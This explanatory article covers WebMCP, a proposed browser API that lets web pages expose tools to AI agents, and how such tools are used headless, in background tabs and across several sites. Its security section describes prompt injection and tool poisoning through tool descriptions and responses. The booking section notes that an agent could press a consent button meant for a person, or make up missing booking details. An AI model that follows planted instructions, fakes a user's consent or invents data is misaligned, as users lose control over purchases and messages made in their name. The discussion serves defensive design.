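# Headless and multi-tab browser agents: using page-exposed tools in the background and across several sites

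## What are page-exposed tools, and what do headless and multi-tab use change?

A browser agent is an AI system that reads and operates web pages to carry out a task for a user, such as finding a hotel with breakfast or renewing a parking permit. Designers build websites for people, so agents have usually had to use the same buttons, menus and forms. Since 2025, engineers at Microsoft and Google have been drafting an alternative called WebMCP. It is a browser API (a set of functions that the browser makes available to a page's scripts) that lets a page offer an agent some of its functions directly, as named tools.

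The designers of WebMCP mainly had in mind a user and an agent working together on a page the user can see. Agents also run in browsers with no visible window, in background tabs, and on several sites within a single task. These settings change who can notice a wrong tool call in time to stop it, and what other data the agent has when it makes the call.

### From clicks to tools

In the older method, which engineers call actuation, the agent operates a page through its human interface by simulating clicks and typing. InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* describes the usual loop. The agent downloads the DOM, the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, and works out what each button is for. It takes screenshots, analyses them and calculates where to click. When the page changes, it starts again. An advertisement that loads late and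 pushes a button down the page can break the sequence, and each screenshot takes time and uses tokens, the units AI companies use to meter their models.

A page-exposed tool is a function that a web page offers to agents, with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which lists the inputs that the function accepts and their types. Take a ferry company's site. By actuation, an agent might open the menu of departure ports, pick one, do the same for the port of arrival, page through a calendar to the right month, click a day and press the search button, with a fresh look at the page after each step. If the page exposes its ferry search as a tool, the agent sends two port names and a date in one call and gets back a list of crossings. Where no tool fits the task, the agent can still fall back on actuation, as the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* explainer points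 out. (The group, which develops the API, is a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium, or W3C, the body that publishes many of the web's standards.)

Calling a page's tools probably takes fewer tokens and less time than working through its interface, since it removes whole rounds of looking and clicking, but the size of the saving is less certain. In W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the public review of WebMCP by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, Idan Levin reported a benchmark by his own company in which agents that worked through the page's interface used roughly 5 to 10 times the tokens and took 4 to 5 times as long as agents that called its tools. Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who works on the proposal, cited tests by independent developers with similar results. InfoQ quotes an early implementer who measured a cut of about 90% in token use. Most of these figures come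 from people who build on WebMCP, and Search Engine Journal found no specific performance comparison in the official material from OpenAI and Chrome that it reviewed in August 2026. The saving will also depend on the sites and tasks that the tester picks.

### The life of a tool call

The script below registers a ferry search in the current form of the API. The functions `findCrossings` and `showCrossings` stand for code that the site already has.

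```js
const controller = new AbortController();

await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "search-ferries",
  description: "Lists ferry crossings for one date, with prices in euros.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      from: { type: "string", description: "Port of departure" },
      to:   { type: "string", description: "Port of arrival" },
      date: { type: "string", description: "Date, as YYYY-MM-DD" }
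    },
    required: ["from", "to", "date"]
  },
  async execute({ from, to, date }) {
    const crossings = await findCrossings(from, to, date);
    showCrossings(crossings);
    return {
      content: [{ type: "text", text: JSON.stringify(crossings) }]
    };
  }
}, { signal: controller.signal });
```

The explainer describes five steps. In the first, registration, the script gives the browser the tool's name, description and schema, and the function to run. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* specification, as it stood in April 2026, requires the browser to reject a tool if its description is empty or if another tool on the page already has its name. Names can have up to 128 characters. The signal in the last line lets the script remove the tool from the browser's list later by calling `controller.abort()`.

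An agent connected to the page then discovers the tools by asking the browser which ones are active and what inputs they take. The agent has to visit a site to learn whether it has any tools, a limitation that Google (2026) acknowledges in its documentation. The list also changes during a visit. Cloudflare's *WebMCP*, the documentation for a service that runs browsers in the cloud, describes a demonstration hotel site whose first page has three tools. A fourth, for filtering results, appears only after a search leads to the results page.

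In the third step, invocation, the agent's model picks a tool based on its description and writes arguments that match the schema, such as Calais, Dover and a date. In the execution step, the browser passes those arguments to the `execute` function, which runs inside the page. The function can query the company's server and redraw the list of crossings, just as it would after a human search. If the function takes a while, the agent waits. The function's result goes back to the agent as the response, which the model reads before deciding what to do next.

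In the declarative variant, the developer adds a tool name and description to an ordinary HTML form as attributes, and the browser derives the schema from the form's fields. In either variant, the agent relies on the information the page provides about its tools. The April 2026 specification includes a read-only hint, which a site can use to declare that a tool only reads data. The agent may consider this hint when deciding whether a call is safe, but the browser does not verify it.

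Older material uses a different form of the code. *WebMCP API Proposal* (Walderman, Nolan and colleagues, 2025) attached the interface to the browser's `navigator` object and registered whole sets of tools at once with `navigator.modelContext.provideContext()`. *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps* (Brosset, 2026) still used that call in February. In May the W3C Technical Architecture Group (TAG) recommended `document.modelContext` instead. It argued in *Question* (2026) that `navigator` represents the browser as a whole, while a set of tools belongs to a single document. Farolino removed the older form in July and updated the tests that browser makers share, and Mozilla then copied the updated tests into its own code base (Mozilla, *Sync PR 61186*). The new name also fits the lifespan of the tools better, because a browser creates a new document each time it navigates to another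 page, and that page has to register its own tools.

The name WebMCP comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic developed to connect models to outside services. A backend MCP server offers tools from a company's own machines, with no web page open. Both kinds of tool have a name, a description and a schema, and Brosset explains that the browser translates a page's tools into MCP format when it talks to an agent. Where the code runs matters a lot for headless use, because a backend server can answer at any time without a browser, while a page-exposed tool exists only while a browser has the page loaded.

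### From proposal to trial

Alex Nahas came to the idea of page-exposed tools through a problem with logins. MCP had adopted OAuth 2.1, a standard for authorising software to act for a user, but few internal company services had implemented it, according to community notes hosted by the W3C. Users of those services had already signed in through the browser, so Nahas wrote MCP-B, a browser extension that let a site expose tools in the page and rely on the existing login. Jason McGhee independently built something similar and called it WebMCP. Nolan, Walderman and Lee (2025) published a forerunner from Microsoft in July, and the joint proposal by Microsoft and Google engineers followed on 13 August.

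Chrome announced an early preview on 10 February 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. The Decoder reported that month, in *Google's WebMCP moves the web closer to becoming a structured database*, that the preview was open to developers in Google's early preview programme. On 9 June, Google (2026) invited sites to join a Chrome 149 origin trial, a time-limited programme in which a site can use an experimental feature with its real visitors.

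The first large deployments came in August. Shopify, which hosts online shops, put ten tools on every storefront built with its Liquid templates, including one that takes the shopper to the checkout but does not complete the purchase. A day later Cloudflare introduced a preview that adds tools to a customer's pages as they pass through its network, without changing the site's own code. On 25 August OpenAI enabled the browser in its ChatGPT desktop app to use such tools. Search Engine Journal describes all three, and Yoav Weiss confirmed the Shopify deployment first-hand in the Technical Architecture Group's review. By then Farolino had counted about 172 million registrations of script-based tools in the Chrome trial, and about 20,000 from annotated forms. A page registers its tools again each time it loads, so these counts do not measure how often agents called the tools. Search Engine Journal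 found no figures for calls or completed tasks in the material it examined.

By late November 2026, the API was still experimental in every browser that had it. *Imperative API*, Google's reference page (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), listed it as an origin trial on 26 November. The trial is due to run through Chrome 156, with general release estimated for version 157. For other browsers, the best recent record is the unofficial guide *WebMCP*, which was checked against the community group's status table on 5 November. It lists an origin trial in Edge 150, experimental support in Brave's assistant, Leo, and support in ChatGPT's desktop app.

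Neither Firefox nor Safari supports WebMCP. The same guide lists both as "under discussion", which is a fair description only of Firefox. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, took a neutral position, and on 9 October Farolino wrote that Google was working with Mozilla on changes to the API and expected Mozilla to update its position. The team behind WebKit, Safari's engine, formally opposed the proposal on 11 June (date from Osman, 2026, *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility*). The team would rather improve HTML for both people and agents, according to its statement, quoted by Grigsby (2026) in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*.

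WebMCP is not a W3C standard, and it would have to move from a community group to a working group to become one. Participants discussed that move on 25 June, and Mozilla's representative thought it made sense, according to the minutes published by W3C (2026). The Technical Architecture Group shared interim comments on 26 October, without a formal resolution. It saw value in the proposal but wanted several concerns addressed before release, including that sites might end up with functions only agents can reach.

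### Origins, logins and planted instructions

Browsers separate sites by origin, the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. `https://mail.example` and `https://shop.example` are different origins because their hosts differ. Under the same-origin policy, scripts from one origin cannot read another origin's data, so the shop's code cannot read the user's mail even when both sites are open. WebMCP applies the same boundary to a page's tools by default. They are visible only to the browser's built-in agent, the page itself and same-origin frames within it, unless the developer shares them with a named origin.

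This arrangement doesn't cover a browser agent, because the agent is meant to read pages from any origin on the user's behalf. It can read a message on the mail site and then type part of it into a form on the shop's site. The browser treats this like a user reading something in one tab and typing it in another.

An agent can do more on a site where the user is logged in. When the user signs in, the site stores a cookie in the browser, and the browser sends it with every later request so that the site recognises the user. This continuing state is called a logged-in session. A page-exposed tool runs inside the page, so it also runs inside the session. A tool that lists orders will list this user's orders, and the agent never needs a password. Nahas wanted this convenience, but it also means that a mistaken call can spend the user's money or send a message in their name.

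The third danger, indirect prompt injection, comes from the models: a model may follow instructions hidden in content the agent reads as if the user had given them. A language model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell instructions from quoted text. According to Search Engine Journal, Chrome's security guidance names two places where such instructions can enter through page-exposed tools. The first is the tool's name, description or parameters, and an attack there is called tool poisoning. The second is the tool's response, which may contain text the site's owner didn't write, such as a customer's product review.

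A dishonest tool can do something other than what its description promises, without any hidden instructions. WebKit's statement, quoted in Hidde's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, cites the specification's admission that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior". The Decoder reports that the Google developer Andre Cipriani Bandarra thinks the agent, not the API, is responsible for defending against injection. Farolino made a similar argument in August 2026, correctly noting that agents face the same attacks when they work by clicking. That doesn't establish how well any particular agent defends against them.

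### No window, another tab, nobody watching

People often use "headless" loosely for any agent that works out of sight. The word covers three properties that can occur separately.

A headless browser loads pages and runs their scripts like any other browser but doesn't display a window on a screen. In Cloudflare's service, for example, the browser runs on Cloudflare's machines, and the agent controls it over the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface that lets outside programs control Chrome and related browsers. A person can still watch a headless run and take part in it. In the hotel demonstration, the tool that completes a booking waits until someone presses a confirmation button on the page. The user does this in a live view, which shows the remote page and accepts clicks.

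A background tab is an open tab other than the one the user is looking at. For example, a user might set an agent to compare train fares and then switch to another tab to answer mail. The browser has a window and the user is at the computer, but they can't see the agent's page.

An unattended run is one that no person is watching, whether or not the browser has a window. If the same user leaves the fare comparison in the front tab and goes to lunch, the run is unattended even though every step appears on the monitor. Cloudflare also offers a second kind of browser, Kitesurf, which has no window and no live view for anyone to watch. Cloudflare warns that when an agent drives a Kitesurf session through the company's suggested setup, the user cannot confirm a tool that waits for a click, so the hotel booking would stop at its last step.

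| Run | Window on the user's screen | Agent's tab in front | Person watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and agent plan a trip on one page | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent compares fares while the user answers mail | yes | no | no |
| Agent compares fares while the user is at lunch | yes | yes | no |
| Cloudflare session with the live view open | no, only a live view | does not apply | yes |
| Agent-driven Kitesurf session | no | does not apply | no |

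The explainer's use cases all resemble the first row, and it lists headless browsing among its non-goals. There is no easy way for a page to detect which row applies. Farolino told the Technical Architecture Group in August that the API cannot verify whether a human is controlling the browser. The difference between rows matters for any safeguard that relies on a person's answer. A confirmation box protects a user who has the live view open, but it does nothing for a user who is away until they return, and in a Kitesurf session it may never reach anyone.

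The number of sites involved is independent of all this. A multi-tab agent holds several pages open within one task, often from different sites, for example to compare prices at three shops or copy an address from a mailbox into a booking form. Even the explainer's first use case involves some of this. Jen is using a design site to make a flyer for a yard sale, and she tells the agent to take the time of the sale from an e-mail her husband sent. The agent finds the message and puts the details on the flyer, so text from her mail ends up on another company's page.

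Jen asked for that, and she is watching. Farolino's example of it going wrong is a careless agent that types the user's social security number into a pizza site. An agent with one site open and no access to mail or files has little data from elsewhere to leak, even if it runs unattended on a server all night. An agent that moves between a bank, a mailbox and an unfamiliar shop can pass data to the wrong one in the few seconds it takes to fill in a form, even in a visible window while the user watches.

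## How does an agent call a page's tools when no window is visible?

An agent can call a page's tools without a visible window, provided that a browser somewhere has loaded the page and is running its scripts. On 18 May 2026, Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's site for web developers, listed "no support" for calling tools "in a headless state", meaning without a visible window, among the limits of WebMCP. By 7 August, Google had changed the passage to state that headless use "may be possible", but that the API is "primarily designed for local browser workflows with a human in the loop".

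Tool calls run as JavaScript, so a tab or a webview (a browser view embedded in another program) has to be open. This was the reason given in May, but a headless browser has tabs too.

### Why the page has to be running

The browser's list of a page's tools is empty until the page's script has run, so a program that only downloads the HTML finds no script-based tools. It couldn't run them anyway, because their functions depend on the rest of the page's code and on the user's session. The April 2026 specification from the Web Machine Learning Community Group makes the interface available only to a `Window`, the technical name for a page's script environment. A headless page has a `Window` even though nothing appears on a screen, so it can use the interface. The interface is unavailable to service workers, the scripts that can run with no page open, because they have no `Window`.

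*How to Use WebMCP with a Headless Agent (Claude Code) Using Firecrawl* (Bray, 2026) describes calling a page's tools from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs in a terminal and has no browser of its own. Bray used a browser from his employer, Firecrawl, which runs browsers in the cloud for other people's programs. His script first asks Firecrawl to scrape a restaurant's page, which opens a browser session, and then sends code to run inside that page. The code calls `document.modelContext.getTools()` to list the tools and `executeTool()` to run one. The scrape request has to forbid cached copies, because if Firecrawl answers from its cache, the script gets a session number but no live page, and there are no tools to call.

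By "headless agent" Bray means an agent without a browser, not a headless browser. His demonstration shows that a remote program can find and run a tool in a live page, but it did not use Chrome's own implementation of WebMCP. WebMCP was not yet switched on in Chrome's stable release in July, so his page used a polyfill, a script library that imitates a missing browser feature. Polyfills will probably stay in use for a while, since the group working on WebMCP resolved on 20 August to host an official one, according to minutes published by W3C (2026).

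### Calling a tool from an outside program

Bray's code runs inside the page. A program can also work from outside the page through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which has a set of messages for WebMCP. This route is recent. For version 148 of the protocol, Selenium, a browser-testing project, lists messages that report tool calls but no command to make one. For version 149, it lists commands to invoke a tool and to cancel a call. The code for the invoke command went to reviewers on 10 April 2026 (Pfaffe, 2026, *Implement the invokeTool CDP command in blink*).

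Few developers write protocol messages by hand. Puppeteer, a JavaScript library for controlling browsers, wraps them in ordinary functions. The program below uses Puppeteer to call the ferry search from the previous section. According to Puppeteer's WebMCP guide, the program needs Chrome 151 or later and the flag in the fourth line.

```js
import puppeteer from 'puppeteer';

const chrome = await puppeteer.launch({
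  args: ['--enable-features=WebMCP']
});
const ferryTab = await chrome.newPage();
await ferryTab.goto('https://ferries.example/');

const ferrySearch = ferryTab.webmcp.tools()
  .find(entry => entry.name === 'search-ferries');

if (ferrySearch) {
  const reply = await ferrySearch.execute({
    from: 'Calais', to: 'Dover', date: '2026-12-04'
  });
  if (reply.status === 'Completed') {
    console.log(reply.output);
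  } else {
    console.error(reply.errorText);
  }
}
await chrome.close();
```

Puppeteer starts Chrome without a window unless the developer asks for one. The program opens the ferry company's page in a tab and waits for it to load. During loading, the page's script registers its tools, as it would for a person.

To get the list, the program's side of the connection switches on the WebMCP messages. Chrome answers with a `toolsAdded` event that covers every tool registered so far, and sends another whenever the page adds one. Each entry, according to the protocol reference from Chrome DevTools, has the tool's name, description and schema, any hints the site has supplied, and the identifier of the frame that registered it. (A frame is a document within the tab, either the main page or one embedded in it.)

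The call includes a frame identifier, a tool name and the arguments. The code of Chromium (2026), the open-source project behind Chrome, checks first that the frame still exists and then that it has a tool by that name, and returns an error if either check fails. Otherwise the program receives a number for the call, and the page's function starts to run. When the function finishes, Chrome sends a `toolResponded` event with the same number, a status, and the output or an error message.

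Two things can go wrong here that a person at the screen would easily sort out. The first is that a site may register a tool shortly after the page has loaded, for example once its server has confirmed that the user is logged in. The program above would then find no tools and close the browser. A program can avoid this by listening for new tools. The command-line tool agent-browser, which lets a model control a browser, does this for the whole session. According to its WebMCP documentation, tools registered late appear with the browser's next response. To save tokens, the model at first sees only a summary of at most 16 tools, with each description cut to 160 bytes, and it fetches a tool's full schema before calling it.

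The other problem is navigation. If a tool sends the page to another origin, Chromium ends the call with the error "Cannot return tool results after a cross-origin navigation". If the new page has the same origin, it can still deliver a result. When code inside the page calls a tool with `executeTool()` and the call sets off a navigation, the function returns `null`, according to Klepper and Beaufort. The action may still have succeeded after an error or a `null`. If a tool places an order and then sends the customer to a payment company, the call could produce an error after the shop has stored the order, and a program that tries again might place a second one.

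The browser can also run on another company's machine. To use Cloudflare's, a developer gives the agent Chrome DevTools MCP, a program that provides browser controls as MCP tools, and connects it to a Cloudflare address. Cloudflare documents an extra flag that gives the agent one tool to list the page's tools and another to run them. Kitesurf, Cloudflare's browser without a live view, has its own implementation of WebMCP, which does not pass on tools from embedded frames or pop-up pages. According to agent-browser's documentation, remote browsers, Safari and browsers that were already running may not support the WebMCP messages at all. An agent may therefore find no tools on a site that offers them because of the browser it is using, and it can then only fall back on clicking.

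### Booking a room in Paris

The hotel demonstration in Cloudflare's documentation puts these steps together. The user asks an agent for a hotel in Paris with breakfast. The agent opens the site of a fictional hotel chain and finds three tools, `lookup_amenity`, `search_location` and `view_hotel`. It calls `search_location` with this input:

```json
{ "query": "Paris" }
```

The site moves to a results page, which registers a new tool, `filter_search_results`. The agent's first list of tools doesn't include it, so the agent reads the list again and then calls the filter with `breakfast` as the amenity.

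The user then tells the agent to take the first hotel and book it for James Bond. The agent selects the hotel by clicking on it, not by calling a tool. It then calls `start_booking` with no input and `complete_booking` with a first name, a last name and an e-mail address. The second call doesn't return until someone presses the Confirm Reservation button on the page.

In an unattended run, the call stays open, and the agent's developer has to decide in advance what happens next. The simplest choice is to wait in case the user turns up. Cloudflare's sample configuration sets the session to stay alive for ten minutes, which is long enough if the user has stepped away briefly but too short for a job that runs overnight.

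The program can also cancel the call and leave the user a message saying which room it found. Cancelling sends a signal to the page's function, but the site's developer has to write the code that stops the work, as Klepper and Beaufort explain. An agent that cancels should therefore check whether a booking exists before it tries to make another.

A third possibility is that the agent presses the button itself, which would defeat the button's purpose. The agent can click, as it did on the hotel two steps earlier, and a click sent through the DevTools Protocol looks to the page like one from a mouse. The button is evidence of a person's consent only if something outside the page keeps the agent from pressing it. agent-browser's documentation therefore leaves the decision to the program that runs the agent, which should apply its own rules for confirming consequential actions and not accept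 a page's claim that the user has agreed. The April specification from the Web Machine Learning Community Group included `requestUserInteraction`, a function for pausing a tool to ask the user, but its steps were still marked as a to-do.

An unattended agent can go wrong before it reaches any button, by inventing details the user left out. In Bray's restaurant example, if the request omits required details, such as the time or a phone number, the agent "asks or makes them up" and then books the table. When nobody is there to ask, that leaves making them up. Checking the input against the schema won't reveal this, because an invented ten-digit phone number is as valid as a real one. A safer agent would stop and report which details are missing.

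### Background tabs and headless pages

To save power and memory, browsers slow down pages that the user can't see. They did this long before WebMCP existed. The slowdown depends on whether the browser counts the page as hidden, so it mostly affects background tabs, and a headless page may not be slowed at all.

| | Background tab in an ordinary window | Active page in headless Chrome |
|---|---|---|
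| Timers | about once a second at most, and later once a minute | normal speed |
| Animation frames | stop | continue |
| `document.visibilityState` | `hidden` | normally `visible` |
| Features that need a recent click | unavailable without one | unavailable without one |

A tool that relies on timers, which pages use to schedule code for later, can run much more slowly in a background tab. If the ferry tool checks every 200 milliseconds whether the server has finished a search, and the search takes 20 checks, it finishes in four seconds in the front tab. In a background tab, Chrome lets such a timer fire about once a second, so the same search takes about 20 seconds. Once the tab has been hidden for five minutes, Chrome can limit repeated timers to one a minute, and the search could take about 20 minutes. Chrome makes exceptions, for instance for pages that are playing sound. A tool that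 sends one request and waits for the reply is slowed much less, because the reply does not depend on a timer.

Animation frames are a more serious obstacle because a page uses `requestAnimationFrame` to run code just before the browser next draws the page, and the browser stops drawing pages in background tabs. If a tool animates open a results panel and returns its answer only when the animation ends, the call will hang until the user comes back to the tab. The site's developer can avoid this by having the tool return its answer before the animation starts.

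Pages can also react to being hidden. The property `document.visibilityState` changes to `hidden` when the user switches to another tab, and many sites then pause a video or stop refreshing their data. A tool that reads a live price from such a page may return an old one. Chrome may treat even the front tab as hidden when the user minimises its window or covers it completely with another. If memory runs short, Chrome may discard a background tab. The tab still appears in the tab bar, but its document and tools are gone until the page loads again.

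Chrome normally treats a headless page as visible, so the page's timers and animations run at full speed. Some tabs can still be hidden when a headless browser has several open, so Puppeteer turns off background timer throttling when it launches Chrome. The same tool may therefore run faster in a headless browser on a server than in a background tab on the user's laptop.

Whether or not a window is visible, browsers let a page open a pop-up window, go full screen or show a file picker only shortly after the user has clicked or pressed a key. This condition, called transient user activation, lasts about five seconds in Chrome. Chromium's command for calling a tool has no field that marks the call as a user's action, so a developer shouldn't count on a tool call to open a file picker. The agent can meet the condition by first sending a click over the protocol, which the browser counts as the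 user's.

Some headless browsers also lack some of Chrome's features. Lightpanda's *Posts Tagged with “benchmarks”* describes Kitesurf and Lightpanda's own product as headless browsers built from scratch for AI, and reports that such browsers differ in which web APIs they support. Lightpanda competes with Kitesurf, but the claim is plausible, and the difference matters for tools that measure page layout or draw on a canvas. A site developer who has tested a tool only in Chrome can't assume that it works in these browsers.

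Where the browser runs can also matter. SpeedOf.Me, a site that measures internet connections, has a tool for running a test. In the tool's description, reproduced in Ora's *speedof.me*, the site's operators ask headless and scheduled callers to use their API, which needs no browser. A test in a cloud browser would in any case measure the data centre's connection, but the user presumably wanted to test their home connection.

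### Where the login comes from

Alex Nahas began working on page-exposed tools because users had already signed in through their browsers. A headless browser often lacks those logins. Puppeteer launches each browser with a new, temporary profile that has no cookies or saved passwords, unless the developer specifies another. The ferry search would work without a login, but a tool that lists the user's orders would return an error or a login page, or the site might not register it at all.

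To sign in from a fresh profile, the agent needs a password or someone to type it. A password in the prompt also goes to the company that runs the model, and an unattended agent can't sign in to a site that sends a code to the user's phone. Fresh profiles suit public pages and test accounts. Their main advantage is that an agent that misbehaves has no other account to misuse.

A developer can instead copy a session. The user signs in once, the developer saves the cookies and any other stored login data, and the headless browser loads them before it opens the site. The agent never sees the password, but anyone who obtains the saved file can act as the user until the session expires or the site ends it. Some sites also ask for a new login when an existing session is used on a new machine, so a copied session that works on the user's laptop may fail in a data centre.

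The third source is the user's own browser, which already holds the user's sessions. WebMCP's designers had this arrangement in mind, and it requires no copying when the agent is part of the browser. Connecting from an outside program is harder. Since version 136, released in 2025, Chrome has ignored the switches that allow remote control when they are used with the default profile, because thieves were using them to steal cookies. Even if a program can attach to a running browser, that browser may not support the WebMCP messages. The agent also gains access to every other account the user has open, such as bank or email accounts.

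For a task such as checking a delivery date every morning, a separate browser profile signed in to just one shop is a sensible compromise. The profile keeps its login between runs and gives the agent no access to the user's other accounts.

### How much do tool calls save?

The *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026) by nekuda is the most detailed published comparison of tool calls with actuation. It is the source of Idan Levin's estimate, given to the Technical Architecture Group, that actuation uses 5 to 10 times more tokens. Levin's company, nekuda, has a commercial interest in the result, since its products, according to Ora, include a WebMCP plugin for coding agents and a dashboard for sites that have adopted the API.

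The test used eight sites, including a shop, an appointment book, an invoicing system and a blog. Agents attempted 49 tasks, such as finding the price of a haircut or registering two people for a workshop. Five of the ten methods called the sites' tools, and the other five used screenshots, the page's structure, or both. Each method attempted each task three or six times, for a total of 2,352 runs. A program checked the agent's answer against a pattern or checked the site's database, for example to confirm that the registration existed.

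Agents with tools succeeded in 97% of attempts, against 84% to 94% for the other methods. They also used far fewer tokens:

| Model family | Median tokens per task with tools | Median tokens per task with screenshots | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2,584 | 16,315 | 6.3 |
| Claude | 4,504 | 46,347 | 10.3 |
| Gemini | 4,453 | 23,857 | 5.4 |

The ratios, calculated here from the medians, agree well with Levin's estimate. nekuda gives a wider range, 4 to 13 times, because it also compares methods that read the page's structure. It reports a time saving of 3 to 4 times.

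Tool calls save more tokens on longer tasks, because an agent that works from the page has to look at it again after every step. The other methods used about 6 times as many tokens as tool calls for questions that take one or two steps, and about 15 times as many for bookings and purchases of 8 to 15 steps. A tool may save nothing when the agent needs a fact that is visible as soon as the page opens. Gemini needed 1,532 tokens with a screenshot and 3,238 with tools to find which workshop session starts at 11:15.

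All 21 attempts to buy a T-shirt as a guest using tools failed, while 14 of the 27 attempts by other methods succeeded. Agents with tools had only four other failures in the whole test. nekuda doesn't explain why this task failed. The shop's tools may not have covered the whole checkout, and an agent that could both call tools and click might have finished the purchase.

These results are good evidence that tool calls are cheaper on sites with suitable tools, but weaker evidence about the wider web, where tools may be missing or badly described. nekuda doesn't say who wrote the tools for the eight sites, and someone who knows the tasks can easily write tools that fit them. nekuda also chose the sites and tasks, though others can check the scoring because Levin has linked to the raw results.

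The test leaves out the hardest parts of unattended use. In 12 of the 49 tasks, the prompt supplied a username and password, so no agent had to enter a code sent to someone's phone. Also, nekuda did not compare background tabs with visible ones or count how often an agent pressed a button meant for a person.

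## Should page-exposed tools work when nobody is watching or no page is open?

Nothing in WebMCP stops a program from calling a page's tools when no user is watching, but the designers did not aim to support this. The current explainer from the Web Machine Learning Community Group lists headless browsing and fully autonomous workflows as non-goals, although it notes that the tools may work in headless environments.

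People involved in the proposal disagree about whether page-exposed tools should work when nobody is watching or no page is open. Some would limit the tools to pages that a person and an agent use together. Dominic Farolino leaves the choice to the companies that build agents. Others would have headless agents use backend MCP servers, and the WebKit team would rather improve HTML and do without page-exposed tools. Another idea is to let a site's tools run when none of its pages are open.

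### What the non-goals exclude

Both non-goals go back to Microsoft's forerunner of WebMCP, *Web Model Context API* (Nolan, Walderman and Lee, 2025). It describes headless scenarios in which "no human is present to observe progress" as "not a current goal" because headless use raises questions about how the browser starts and which user profile it loads. For agents that work without human oversight, it suggests A2A, a protocol for communication between autonomous agents.

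The August 2025 explainer from the Web Machine Learning Community Group repeated these reasons. The current version leaves them out and says only that the API is primarily for local browser workflows with a human in the loop.

The 2025 wording conflates having no visible browser window with having nobody watching. A rule against headless browsers would block a Cloudflare session that someone is following through the live view. But it would allow an agent to keep working in a visible tab while the user is at lunch, which is riskier because nobody would notice a mistake.

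### The case for a shared page

One argument for a shared page is that users often begin with a vague goal and refine it as they go, as the Web Machine Learning Community Group pointed out in 2025. In one of its examples, Maya needs a dress for a friend's wedding. She asks the agent for dresses in her size, finds there are still too many, and gives it a photo of a dress she likes. She then picks one from the shorter list herself. An agent working overnight would have had to guess most of these choices.

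Other examples in the explainer show the user checking the agent's work. When Jen's agent edits her flyer, the design site displays the edits as "uncommitted" changes that she can review. The tool for ordering prints takes her to the checkout and leaves the final click to her. John, a software developer, asks his agent to correct a file, and the code-review site shows the correction as a suggestion he can accept or reject.

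These examples show that the tools are useful when a person is present, but not that they are dangerous when nobody is. Jen could give her instructions, go to bed, and in the morning find the edits ready for review and the order waiting at the checkout. The site protects her mainly by leaving the last step to her. If the tool placed the order at once, watching the screen would help her very little, because the order would go through before she could react.

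Site owners have a commercial reason to prefer a shared page. One of the explainer's goals is to prevent disintermediation, in which an agent deals directly with a company's server and the user never sees the company's website. Page-exposed tools let the company keep its branding and its contact with the customer. In an unattended session, the company's code still runs but nobody sees the page, so the company loses most of that benefit.

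### Who decides whether a person must be present?

On 3 August 2026, members of the W3C Technical Architecture Group (TAG) met several people working on WebMCP. TAG member Matthew Atkinson asked whether the specification should distinguish agents inside the browser from headless ones, which may have no human driving them. According to TAG's published minutes, which paraphrase the speakers, Farolino replied that the difference is minimal for the API. A program can control a browser through the DevTools Protocol and reach the same tools. The API cannot verify that a human is driving, so he called it "a product decision".

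Chrome's plans fit this answer. Chrome's engineers described the trial in a notice called the *Intent to Experiment*. The notice presents the DevTools messages for WebMCP as support for debugging, but a program can use the same messages to make real bookings.

Farolino is right that a page can't get reliable proof of a person's presence. A browser can detect whether it started without a window and when it last received a click, and it could pass that information to the page. But a program that controls the browser can also send clicks, so the signal would be reliable only if the browser's maker also controlled the agent.

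An unpublished draft of the Microsoft engineers' 2025 proposal gave the page the name of each agent that connected, so that a site could offer different tools to different agents. The engineers abandoned the idea because it added complexity and because, as Nolan and colleagues explain, the page could not verify the agent's identity. A page would find it just as hard to check an agent's claim that its user is watching.

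Whoever builds the agent decides whether it can use page-exposed tools without a user watching. Google decides for Gemini in Chrome, OpenAI decides for the browser in ChatGPT, and the author of a Puppeteer script decides for that script. The company whose site offers the tool has no say. The same booking tool might wait for a user's approval in one agent and run without it in another, and the site would have no reliable way to tell the two calls apart.

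An unenforced non-goal gives users little protection in this situation. It can persuade some agent makers to keep a person involved, but others can ignore it. It can also do harm if a site's developer reads that the API is for workflows with a human in the loop and leaves out a check, expecting the user to notice mistakes. Developers should write every tool as if nobody is watching. For a large payment, the company's server could require approval through the customer's phone, which works whether or not the browser has a window.

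The non-goal also gives the designers a reason to leave hard questions unanswered. When the Architecture Group discussed the proposal on 13 July, Marcos Cáceres asked what happens if an agent meets a login prompt. Another member found that the explainer glossed over several awkward cases of authorisation. A third thought the designers had left some details open on purpose, to allow for different ways of working with agents. A user at the screen can log in, but an unattended agent needs a rule for what to do, and such agents can already use the API.

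Chrome could enforce the non-goal by disabling WebMCP whenever the browser starts without a window. That would mostly inconvenience developers, who use headless browsers to test their sites. Anyone who wanted to run an agent unattended could still start an ordinary browser on a server with a simulated display, or leave one open on a laptop. The agent could also click through the site instead of calling its tools. Sarah Drasner, who took part in the August meeting, argued that reviewers should compare outcomes with and without WebMCP. By that standard, a ban on headless tool calls would achieve little, because headless agents would still run and would lose only a more efficient way of using sites.

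### When is a backend server the better choice?

Liad Yosef, another participant in the August meeting, thought that headless agents did not need to go through the web at all. A company that wants to serve them can build something separate that doesn't depend on a page. Google's guidance draws a similar line. Klepper and Kulikowski (2026), in *When to use WebMCP and MCP*, compare a backend MCP server to a call centre, which customers can reach at any time, and WebMCP to an expert in the shop, who can help only while the customer is there. They set out the differences as follows:

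| | Backend MCP server | Page-exposed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | On the server | In the page |
| Availability | Whenever the server is running | Until the page closes |
| Login | Separate credentials for the server | The session in which the user is already signed in |
| How the agent finds the tools | The user or the app adds the server | The page registers them |
| Best use | Background tasks and data access | Actions in the page, tasks that use the session, web automation |

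"Web automation" in the last row is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the non-goals. Klepper and Kulikowski also write that any client with access to the rendered page can call its tools, and they do not say that a person has to be present. They mainly advise companies on where to put each function.

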